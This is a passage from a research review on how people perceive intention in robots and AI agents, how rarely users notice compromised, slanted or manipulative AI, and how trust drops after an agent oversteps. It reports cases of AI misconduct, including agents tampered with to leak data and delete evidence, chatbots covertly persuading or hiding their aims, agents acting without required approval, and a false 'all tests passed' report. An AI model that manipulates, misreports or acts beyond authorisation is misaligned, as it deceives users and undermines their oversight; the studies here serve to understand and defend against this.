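The robot's swearing, insults and cheating all provoked visible emotion. The first two mostly amused people, while the cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. People also talked back to the robot when it cheated. On average, 35 percent of what players in the cheating group said during the game came in the two rounds where the robot cheated. The equivalent figures were 15 percent for insults, 10 percent for swearing and 7 percent for stretching.

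Afterwards the players described the robot in their own words, and two coders, who did not know which robot each player had met, judged whether the description treated it as an agent. Descriptions of the cheating robot did so significantly more often than descriptions of the stretching robot, and they mentioned more beliefs, intentions and desires. Cheating did not differ significantly from swearing or insults, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It therefore shows that cheating makes a robot seem more like an agent than a harmless interruption does, but not whether cheating has a different effect from other bad behaviour.

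### Three explanations compared

The Yale results help distinguish between three possible reasons people see a mind in a robot: they are especially alert to cheating, they react more strongly to negative events, or they notice that the robot broke a rule.

The broken-rule explanation fits the results worst. Players did not treat a robot that cheated to lose as an agent, even though it broke the rules as plainly as one that cheated to win. The results for the swearing and insulting robots are also evidence against this explanation, but weak evidence because the groups were small. That comparison is also flawed because the cheating robot moved its hand as well as speaking, while the rude robots only spoke. Some of the apparent effect of cheating may therefore be the difference between actions and words that Short and colleagues had already found.

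The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, because the cheat that benefits the robot also hurts the player. Neither fully explains the results for ties. A robot that turned its loss into a tie improved its own result and denied the player a win, yet it looked less like an agent than a robot that cheated to win. An experimenter could separate the two explanations with a robot whose arm jams, making the player lose a round. If people see more agency in the jammed robot too, the bad outcome for the player explains the effect.

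The false declarations in the first experiment are a problem for all three. They broke a rule, were a form of cheating, and went against the player, but players saw them as a malfunction. It seems that people have to accept an event as something the machine did before they ask why it did it. People may never see many strange software events that way. They probably do when an agent deletes a folder, because somebody or something evidently deleted it.

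### Harmful side effects

In the games, the robot's goal was the player's loss. Users of AI agents more often suffer harm as a side effect, as when an agent repairs a program and destroys something else. Joshua Knobe's story of the chairman and the environment concerns this kind of harm. Knobe also ran a version about a lieutenant and his soldiers, in which 77 percent of people called the harmful side effect intentional and 30 percent said the same of the helpful one. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates classic experiments to test whether language models answer as human participants did, Knobe questioned 120 people in a Manhattan park, 78 about the chairman and 42 about the lieutenant.

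A full test on machines would put an AI system in the chairman's place and compare a harmful side effect with a helpful one. Stuart and Kneer (2021) ran part of this test in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, but they compared harm with no harm rather than with a benefit. In their story, "Jarvis" manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each of 513 people read one version, in which Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether the season was dry, so that many local people fell ill, or rainy, so that nobody was harmed.

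People judged how wrong the action was mainly by whether Jarvis knew. The harm made only a small difference, and on average it did not matter whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. The result bears on the earlier point that a broken instruction reveals a motive only if the agent knew it was breaking one, although people were judging wrongness rather than intention. If people reason about agents as they did about Jarvis, a user's verdict on a real agent should depend on what the user believes it knew, which the user has to guess.

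*Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) showed 179 people videos of a game of Battleship and asked them about intention. In the videos, a human or a robot either played fairly or cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire and calling the shot a miss. On a 7-point scale, cheating raised the human player's rating for intentionality from 5.02 to 5.81 and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29. The robot's increase was only marginally significant, so it may be due to chance. Ullman and colleagues connect the overall increase to Knobe's finding, since an immoral act looked more intentional than a neutral one. The viewers were only bystanders, which suggests that people can see more intention in cheating even when they are not the victim.

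Viewers also rated the robot as slightly more intelligent when it cheated, and the human as slightly less intelligent. Ullman and colleagues suggest that cheating may have seemed clever and novel for a robot.

In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people read about an immoral or a neutral act by a human or a chatbot. The immoral act raised what the study calls negative moral agency, roughly the capacity to do wrong, more for the chatbot than for the human. This does not necessarily contradict the Battleship result, because the two studies asked different questions. A larger rise also does not necessarily mean a higher final rating, because people may see a chatbot as less capable of wrongdoing to begin with.

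### When a false statement counts as a lie

Lying, in the ordinary sense, means saying something you believe to be false, usually to deceive. Calling a machine a liar therefore credits it with a belief and an intention. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people would do this. In his story, a hotel receptionist called Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. When a guest asks for her, Ken says she is not in the hotel. Some of the 333 participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence".

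When the manager was in her office, 92 percent of participants said Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. In another version, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. Even then, 75 percent said the human had lied and 64 percent said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more of participants thought Ken had intended to deceive the guest. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human.

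These answers seem to conflict with those of Nico's opponents, who heard a robot say something false and put it down to a fault. The most likely reason is that Kneer's readers knew from the story what Ken thought, so they only had to decide whether the word "lie" applied. The players heard only a false sentence and had to work out why the robot had said it. A developer who reads "all tests passed" above a list of failures is in the players' position. Kneer's experiment shows that people are willing to call a machine a liar once they accept that it knew better, but not how often they would accept this about a real machine.

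People's willingness to attribute mental states to machines also depends on the setting. Kneer reports that when he and Stuart let people choose weaker wording for the robot Jarvis, such as "knew" in quotation marks, most still said the robot really knew. But in related research on art, people who accepted a machine's painting as art would not say that the machine had wanted to make a painting or had made it intentionally. Kneer suggests that people attribute mental states to machines in moral settings that they don't attribute in others. When a user loses a day's work to a tool that was told to leave that work alone, the situation is closer to the moral settings than to the artistic one.

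People can also blame those behind the machine. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* uses the term "hidden state deception" for a robot that disguises a goal or ability it has. Most participants thought this could not be justified, and they tended to blame the robot's developers or owners, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*. In the terms used for AI agents, they treated the concealment as designed in.

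### Suspicious favours

A recent experiment shows that people sometimes look for a motive even when an agent's odd behaviour benefits them. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 664 Americans to imagine looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar area. A robot or a man points out a free space, and in half the versions also offers $10 to anyone who parks there. "Phantom costs" are the hidden motives and risks people imagine when an offer seems too good and nobody explains it.

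The $10 raised phantom costs from 3.1 to 4.55 on a 7-point scale, and this suspicion made people less likely to park in the space. When participants explained the offer in their own words, they cited programming or malfunction more often for the robots than for the man, for whom only two people did so. But they explained a robot's behaviour by what it wanted or intended more often when it offered money. This seems to conflict with the result for the robot that cheated to lose, which also did its opponent a favour but was not credited with a mind. The difference may be that people can easily imagine a self-interested reason for the parking offer, such as a trap, but not for losing at rock-paper-scissors.

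Even so, participants rated the robots and the man as slightly lower in intentionality when they offered money (4.14, against 4.44 without it). This is probably because the scale averages ratings of how rational, self-reliant, intelligent and intentional something seems. A senseless offer can make a robot look less rational while also making people wonder what it is after. Lebrun and colleagues would have concluded that odd generosity makes robots seem less purposeful if they had used only the ratings, and more purposeful if they had used only the written explanations.

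A good explanation can ease the suspicion, at least among humans. In earlier research that Lebrun and colleagues describe, people avoided a very cheap flight because they feared it was unsafe, but worried less when they learned that it was cheap because the seats were uncomfortable. An agent that makes an unrequested improvement without giving a reason may therefore attract suspicion that a one-line note would have prevented, though this has yet to be shown for agents. The students in the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues were surprised that their agent had written an extra file, but their surprise doesn't show that they suspected a motive.

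### From robots to AI agents

Robots have hands and often faces, which coding agents lack, but this difference may matter less than it seems. In the parking experiment, the four most machine-like robots aroused similar amounts of suspicion, though they ranged from Jibo, which hardly resembles a human, to Romeo, which has a recognisably human shape. Only Geminoid, a near-copy of a living man, aroused more. However, all of the robots spoke in fluent sentences, as AI agents do, so the experiment does not show how suspicious people would be of a machine that neither looks nor talks like a person.

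A bigger difference is that participants had little at stake. The worst that happened to any of them was losing a round of rock-paper-scissors, and many only read a story or watched a video. If people see more purpose when they have more to lose, the experiments understate how strongly a developer reacts to an empty folder. But developers know more about software than most museum visitors do, and might think of a technical cause first. We can't tell from the experiments which influence is stronger. Most participants also answered before conversational AI was in wide use, and people who now work with it every day may have a different idea of normal machine behaviour.

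The questions in these studies also fit AI agents imperfectly. Waytz and colleagues averaged ratings of intentions with ratings of consciousness and emotions, so a person can give an agent a low overall score and still be quite suspicious of its aims. For example, someone could be sure that a coding agent feels nothing, rate it 1 for both consciousness and emotions, and still suspect that it is working towards something they did not ask for.

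Finally, the experiments measured how readily people see intentions, but not how accurately. Clocky had no mind. In the cheating experiments, the researchers had planned every act of cheating and operated the robots by remote control. A player who sensed an intention behind the changed gesture was therefore right that there was one, but wrong to attribute it to the robot instead of the researchers.

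## Experiments on whether people notice an AI working against them

### Hits and false alarms

To measure how well people can tell when an AI system is working against them, researchers need some trials in which it does so and some in which it behaves honestly. The *hit rate* is the share of interference that people notice, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest behaviour that they suspect.

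Neither rate means much alone, since a user who suspected everything would have a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory deals with this by modelling a person who raises the alarm whenever the evidence passes some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the person tells interference from honest work. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence it takes before they raise the alarm. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models act and when they hold back, gives the standard formulas:

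d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is about −1.28. If users notice 30 percent of interference and suspect 10 percent of honest work, d′ is −0.52 − (−1.28), or about 0.76. A d′ of 0 means that they cannot tell the two apart, and a higher c means that they are slower to raise the alarm. Some hypothetical users show how the numbers move:

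| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 31% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

If a study reported only hits, a user with 60 percent hits and 31 percent false alarms would appear twice as good as one with 30 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms, although they differ almost entirely in how suspicious they are. The second user would also look the same as someone who got 30 percent hits by guessing.

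False alarms matter even more when interference is rare. Suppose an agent works against its user in 10 jobs out of 1,000. A user who notices 30 percent of those jobs and wrongly suspects 10 percent of the other 990 would be right 3 times and wrong 99 times, so only about 3 percent of their suspicions would be correct.

Studies also define a hit differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), it means accepting correct AI advice, while in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where language models are the overseers, it means rejecting a flawed recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* hypothesises that a longer record of how an AI reached its answer makes an overseer more likely to reject the answer, even when it is correct. If human users react the same way, a longer record could raise their hit rate, in this second sense, without making them better at telling flawed answers from correct ones.

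### Agents turned against their users

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised by tampering with information or tools the agents relied on. Each person did three of the nine jobs, which included writing cover letters, choosing between job candidates, preparing a medical report, comparing transport prices and answering email. The tampering could make an agent favour the wrong candidate, overstate a competitor's price or pass on private details. An outsider's interference steered these agents, which had no aims of their own, but their users faced much the same problem of noticing that an agent was working against them.

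About 87 percent of the participants used language models frequently or every day, and 39 percent worked in IT or other technical jobs. Beforehand, three-quarters said they were confident that they could spot problems in AI output.

The researchers then asked people whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", and 14.1 percent answered "yes" or "unsure". The rate was 8.6 percent among people who saw only a general notice at the start, 20.0 percent among those who saw a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0 percent among those whose work was interrupted by an alert when the agent produced suspicious output. Only 2.7 percent of the people with the general notice could say what had gone wrong, so many of those who answered "yes" or "unsure" had only a vague sense that something was off.

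These percentages seem to be averages over jobs, because Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 people, or 28 percent, as having noticed an attack. The overall figure is also uncertain, because the paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. With equal groups, the overall rate would be nearly 18 percent, but people missed most of the interference either way.

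When people said that the output didn't match what they expected, they reported something odd 24 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent otherwise. Low trust in the agent during the job made almost the same difference. However, people answered these questions after finishing the work, and anyone who had spotted a problem would naturally say that the output was inconsistent and that they hadn't trusted the agent. Their answers may therefore describe the result of noticing a problem more than what led them to notice it.

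Answers people gave beforehand avoid this difficulty. Those who had experienced or heard of problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for the rest. Neither how often people said they double-checked AI output nor how confident they were in spotting problems made a difference.

Li and colleagues also describe an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed less than other users. With the general notice, 6.8 percent of technical professionals noticed, compared with 9.6 percent of other users, but in groups of this size the difference could easily be chance. The result for education is firmer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6 percent of the time, and everyone else 10.7 percent. The proposed explanation is that experts judge the quality of an agent's output and trust how it works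 without checking. This is plausible for programmers but has not been tested directly.

The effect of the alert depended heavily on the job.

| Job | Noticed with a notice at the start | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Comparing transport prices | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A user can reread a letter in a minute but has to look elsewhere to check a quoted fare. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates three requirements: the evidence must be available, and the person must detect it and interpret it correctly. An alert helps with detection, but it cannot supply a fare that isn't on the screen. The percentages are rough, because if 60 people received the alert, only about 20 did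 each job, and 15 percent of 20 is three people.

The experiment cannot show whether the warnings made people better at detecting interference. Every job contained an attack, so there was no way to measure how often people would wrongly suspect an honest agent. If the false-alarm rate had been 3 percent with the notice and 12 percent with the alert, d′ would have been about 0.5 in both groups, and the alert would only have made people more suspicious. The alert was also itself a clue, because it appeared in response to suspicious output, so a hit rate of 25 percent looks rather low.

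Reminders and alerts also had an unwanted side effect, because people who still missed the attack often said they now trusted AI agents more. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety", apparently taking it as a sign that somebody was keeping watch.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

In another group of experiments, the AI does the job the user gave it but favours one side. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were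 also more likely than people who wrote without AI to say they held that opinion themselves.

Jakesch and colleagues measured awareness indirectly, by asking whether the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Participants could agree because they had not noticed the slant or because they shared it. The control group had no assistant, so the researchers could not measure how often people would report a slant in an assistant that had none.

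Several of the same researchers tested the idea again with 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's views again moved towards the assistant's position, and a majority did not realise that the suggestions were biased. Scientific American reports that people also tended not to notice the change in their own thinking. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped".

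*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why such a slant is hard to see. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, so each acceptance felt like their own choice. But the assistant had decided which ideas they saw, and writers cannot judge suggestions that never appear. This explanation fits the other results, but it still needs its own test because the study was not designed to establish cause.

More people notice a slant when it is strong and the subject is party politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans discussed political topics and a city budget with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. Afterwards, 54 percent of those with a partisan chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. Their decisions still shifted. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot increased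 the share of the budget they gave to veterans' services by 5.5 percentage points and reduced education's share by 5.7 points.

The 54 percent hit rate can't be interpreted without knowing how many people who had the neutral chatbot also suspected bias. Fisher and colleagues asked them the same question but did not report how many said yes, because their analysis concerned only missed bias. If 20 percent of the neutral group suspected bias, d′ would be about 0.9. If half did, it would be 0.1, and the participants would have been close to guessing. Half might have said yes, since they were asked directly whether a chatbot discussing politics was biased "in any way".

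In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent chose one. With a chatbot that also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8 percent did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2 percent chose a sponsored book, and only 22.3 percent reported any bias. When the researchers also told it to hide what it was doing, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book and 14.6 percent reported bias.

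Every group was exposed to some promotion, so we use the group with the neutral chatbot as an approximate baseline. The published accuracy figures imply that about 10 percent of that group reported bias. If we treat this as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.2 for hidden persuasion, so people had some ability to detect open persuasion but very little ability to detect hidden persuasion. Both values are probably slight underestimates, because the neutral chatbot listed sponsored books first and some of the people who reported bias may have noticed this. The few who reported bias were often right about which books the chatbot favoured, with 80 percent accuracy among those who suspected the openly persuasive chatbot.

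People can also notice an AI's bias without resisting it. In the budget experiment, people who recognised the bias shifted about as much as people who did not, though the groups were small and the researchers had not assigned anyone to notice. Salvi and colleagues tested disclosure more directly by warning some shoppers and labelling the sponsored books. Of the shoppers who were warned, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without the disclosure, a difference that could be chance. Even with the labels, shoppers scored only 35 percent on average at identifying promoted books. Some may have read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book without connecting it to the chatbot's advice.

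People may also notice a distortion, dislike it and still accept it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,939 people who wrote about politics with and without AI help. The AI text made the writers seem more opinionated and more privileged to readers. The writers objected to many of these changes, but preferred the AI text even after learning about them. A user who keeps an agent's work may therefore have seen what is wrong with it.

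### Looking for faults and missing them

Most people in these experiments had no particular reason to be on guard, but the participants in Virk and Liu's *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) did. Virk and Liu asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find shortcomings in eight data analyses that a language model had written. Each task carried a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the method used in their own words. The three best performers earned a bonus worth 75 percent of their basic pay.

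Participants still missed serious flaws, meaning ones that could lead to a bad business decision. Some of these went unnoticed by every participant, and no flaw was caught consistently. Lack of technical knowledge only partly explains this. For example, most participants did not notice that an explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, which a marketer would be expected to know about.

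Virk and Liu then tried clearer layouts with 18 more people. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the original ten participants noticed, compared with eight of the nine who saw the analysis broken into steps. When the steps came with alternative methods, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the extra material made a simple mistake harder to spot. The effects were inconsistent across the other tasks, and groups of nine are too small to settle which layout is best.

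The flaws in this study were ordinary errors, so it does not measure how well people detect a hostile agent. But it does show that human review can be a limited safeguard. If motivated people cannot find faults they know are present, they would presumably do no better if an agent had left the same faults on purpose.

### What people catch and what they miss

The clearest pattern is that people notice errors in an AI's work more easily than omissions. Virk and Liu's participants flagged faulty logic more often than omitted steps, and when the AI had to propose new factors for predicting sales, nobody named the ones it had left out.

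The sales chatbot also relied heavily on omission. Shoppers were most likely to buy a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Salvi and colleagues did not control which techniques the chatbot used, so they can't be sure that these ones caused the purchases. But a shopper who has only a dull description to go on may reasonably conclude that the book is dull.

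Whether people notice harm seems to depend more on how visible it is than on how serious or permanent it is. In the email job, the compromised agent sent private information to an outsider and then deleted the evidence, which no user could reverse. People with the general notice reported something odd only 9.3 percent of the time. In the medical job, participants rated the tampering as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3 percent of the time. Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act on a known risk. However, judging by the sample questions they published, participants learned of the tampering before rating its severity, so the ratings do not show that people recognised the danger while they worked.

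None of these experiments included a sudden, obvious loss like the deletion of 48,218 files, though it seems safe to assume that most people would notice one. Users' own accounts cannot confirm this, because people report only the interference they notice, not, for example, something an agent left out without their noticing.

There is even less evidence on how often people suspect honest work. The nearest thing to a recorded false alarm is a comment from a real estate manager in Virk and Liu's first survey, who objected that the AI should have used more of the data for testing its model than for training it. The AI had used 80 percent for training, which is normal. Virk and Liu mention that participants made other mistaken criticisms but did not count them.

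## Experiments on trust after an AI oversteps

Most people in the experiments on hidden interference did not notice the interference, so they had no reason to trust the AI less. In another group of experiments, participants could see what the AI had done, or the researchers pointed it out. The researchers measured how far trust fell and whether it came back.

### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally and colleagues ran the most direct test of overreach. Their 20 participants, all computer science undergraduates, knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. Each did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted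 it to ask before acting.

| Job | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

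OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this when the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the job, though that wording does encourage complaints. Students wanted to be asked first significantly more for the email than for any other job, and they trusted OpenClaw significantly less with it than with three of the other four.

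The researchers designed the submission check to have the highest stakes, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of a graded assignment. It scored like the easy jobs, probably because OpenClaw only named a file, which the student could open and check before submitting it, whereas the email went straight to another person and could not be recalled. High stakes alone do not make people withdraw their trust. It is less clear what does, because the email differed from the submission check in several ways at once. It was irreversible, an outsider saw it, and it could embarrass the student in front of a professor.

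Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the task well. It differs from automation surprise because these students were not confused. They knew the agent had sent the email and thought the email was adequate, but wished they had seen it first. Explaining the action afterwards helps a confused user but not one who wanted a say beforehand. The schedule file that OpenClaw wrote unannounced is closer to automation surprise, and one student complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it.

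"Without authorisation" needs some qualification here, because the job was to draft *and send* an email. The student who had told the agent to send it still wanted a pause, explaining that they might have wanted to include or leave out some detail. They had given the instruction before the email was written, so they had authorised sending an email without approving its contents. Many instructions to agents have the same gap, since people usually approve a job before anyone knows exactly what it will involve.

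The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a weaker email. Alternatively, the students may have rated it lower because it was sent too soon. The study asked only one question per quality, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also had only 20 students, all from one university, who did the jobs in the same order. They used a version of one agent that happened to send email without a preview. Pochampally and colleagues argue that people would react more strongly with real accounts, which seems right but is untested. Afterwards, none of the students ruled out using the agent again, but 18 of the 20 thought it riskier than a chatbot, and nine would use it only for low-risk personal jobs.

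### A rule broken in the middle of the week

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) separated authorisation from quality more cleanly. The study asked 30 students and professionals to read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week and imagine they were its user. In one log, the user tells the agent on the first day to always get confirmation before adding study sessions to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth, after the user has repeated the rule, it adds a session without asking and then reports what it did. The session is the right one and the slot was free, so no harm follows.

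Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points in the week. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent ignored a user preference it had previously respected, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent went back to respecting the preference. In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as appropriate (4.71). When one violation followed another, trust fell by a further 0.44 points.

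In some of the logs, the agent had the opposite fault and kept asking for approval after the user had told it to go ahead. This also reduced trust, but participants minded it less. Oh and colleagues then had them choose between an agent that respected the user's preference but left the work incomplete and one that completed the work but disregarded the preference. When the user had asked to approve everything first, 68.3 percent of choices went to the agent that left the work incomplete. When the user had delegated the decision, only 15.0 percent did. Participants would usually put up with needless questions to get complete work, but they usually would not accept an agent that skipped a required question.

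Participants also expected the agent to follow the user's rule even when they would have set a different one. When two agents did equally good work, participants preferred the one that followed the rule in 90.6 percent of the cases where they disagreed with the rule and 85.7 percent of the cases where they agreed with it. They seem to have been judging whether the agent kept to what its user had asked, which is the integrity part of trust.

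The drop in trust is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the questionnaire reminded people of their earlier trust rating and asked whether the agent should have checked with the user first. Someone glancing at a calendar on a busy day might never notice that the agent hadn't asked. The week was also too short to show whether a month of good behaviour would have restored trust.

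Oh and colleagues also had language models judge trust, in simulated runs of many agents. The models' trust ratings correlated much more strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) than with whether the agent had respected the user's preference (0.23). A developer who tested an agent only with such judges could easily miss the behaviour that drives human users away.

### When people learn of a hidden aim

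Unlike the agents in these two studies, the chatbot in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had a secret purpose, and the experiment tested what happens when people find this out in the middle of a conversation. The researchers had 488 people ask for advice on a topic such as managing money, and secretly instructed the chatbot to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled each manipulative reply, and users could click the label to see the phrase in question, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

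On a 7-point scale, people who saw the labels rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51, compared with 5.02 for people who didn't. They also rated it much less ethical (2.81 against 4.59) but only somewhat less capable (4.09 against 5.09). Their intention to act on its advice was 3.23, against 4.24. The two groups differed more in their trust in the chatbot's intentions (0.84 standard deviations) than in their plans to act on its advice (0.52). This may be partly reasonable, since a manipulative adviser can still give useful advice.

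The labels did reduce the chatbot's influence on people's beliefs. Participants moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the view the chatbot was pushing when they had the labels, compared with 15.3 points when they did not. The general warnings in the writing experiments and the disclosures in the bookshop experiment were far less effective. Perhaps DISARM worked better because it flagged particular phrases while people were reading them, but Smith and colleagues tested all its features together and cannot say which one mattered. The labels also came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which no real product could count on having. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of human readers.

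Even when they could see the labels, people seldom confronted the chatbot. They went along with it in 40.5 percent of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6 percent. They were about six times as likely to dispute what it said as to challenge its motives.

Trust in AI in general also fell in both groups. People without the labels rated AI assistants' honesty about what they are trying to do at 5.03 before the conversation and 4.52 afterwards. With the labels, the rating fell from 4.83 to 4.26. Smith and colleagues attribute this to contact with a manipulative agent. However, they took the second measurement after telling everyone about the manipulation, so the news alone may have caused the drop. The groups did differ on one question, whether AI assistants have users' best interests in mind. That belief dropped from 4.61 to 4.18 among people who had seen the labels and barely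 changed among the others.

No participant in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether DISARM would help people tell good advice from bad or make them distrust any chatbot that carried its labels.

### Why betrayal costs more than failure

People often react more strongly to a betrayal than to an equally harmful accident. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, a paper on measuring this tendency, describes *betrayal aversion* as a strong dislike of violations of trust. It makes people less willing to take a risk that could end in betrayal, or more willing to punish a betrayal afterwards.

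Researchers disagree about whether betrayal requires intent. Some say it must be deliberate and self-interested, so a mistake never qualifies. Others say an object can betray its owner. Early research on the subject used car airbags to study the norm that a thing should not cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory when a test of a safeguard against deletion deleted it, which counts as a betrayal under that norm but as a bug if betrayal requires intent.

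Some of the evidence comes from trust games, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can share the proceeds or keep them. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review of this research, describes an experiment by Aimone and colleagues in which players chose to trust 63 percent of the time when a computer drew the partner's decision at random, but only 49 percent of the time when a human had made it. Another person received the partner's money in both cases, so generosity towards the partner cannot explain the difference. But the effect came mainly from men, and the review also cites evidence against betrayal aversion, the idea that people dislike being betrayed by someone more than losing the same amount by chance.

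Unlike that computer, which made no choices, AI agents appear to make many. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises a theory of how this affects trust. If a machine seems to have little agency, people's trust depends on what they think of its designer. The more it seems to think, plan and act for itself, the more they feel they are trusting the machine, and the worse they expect a betrayal to feel. Unpredictability also makes a machine seem to have more agency, as it did with the erratic gadgets. A designer who gives an agent a name and a voice to increase trust could therefore reduce it.

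The proponents of this theory did not test it with an experiment. The DISARM results are consistent with it, since the labels damaged the chatbot's reputation for ethics more than for ability, but Smith and colleagues did not vary how much agency the chatbot seemed to have. A proper test would compare the loss of trust after two agents commit the same overstep, one presented as a simple script and the other as a colleague.

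### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Research on repairing trust distinguishes two kinds of damage. People lose trust after a *competence violation* because a system seems unable to do the job, and after an *integrity violation* because it seems not to keep to what was agreed. Among humans, the two call for different responses. *I Don’t Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) describes a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people playing a hiring manager watched interviews with an accountant. Some heard that the accountant had once filed a client's taxes wrongly through ignorance of the rules, while others heard that the error was deliberate. An apology won more trust than a denial after the competence violation, but less after the integrity violation.

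The usual explanation is that people weigh evidence about skill and evidence about honesty differently. They still regard a mathematician who solves a very hard problem as great after a slip in addition, but they regard a student caught cheating once as a cheat, however many exams the student sat honestly. Apologizing for dishonesty therefore confirms a serious flaw, whereas apologizing for incompetence admits little. *Denial and Empathy*, which reviews such studies of people, adds that refusing to confirm or deny also works poorly after an integrity violation.

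Sebo and colleagues had 82 people play a shooting game against Echo, a small humanoid robot that promised not to use a power that would freeze the player's spaceship. In the third round it used the power anyway and exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" (a competence violation) or "Yes! You're immobilized!" (an integrity violation). After the round, it either apologised or denied using the power.

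In the next round, players could freeze the robot, Echo, in return or take a bonus. Freezing Echo earned 58 points on average, and the bonus earned 90. Players were significantly more likely to retaliate if Echo had gloated than if it had claimed a mistake, and significantly more likely if it had denied the act than if it had apologised.

Denial seems to have backfired for the robot, Echo, though it had helped the accountant. One plausible reason is that the hiring managers had only an accusation and could give the accountant the benefit of the doubt, whereas Echo's opponents had just seen the violation themselves. A user with an agent's logs can also see what happened, so a denial is a second violation that the user can easily check.

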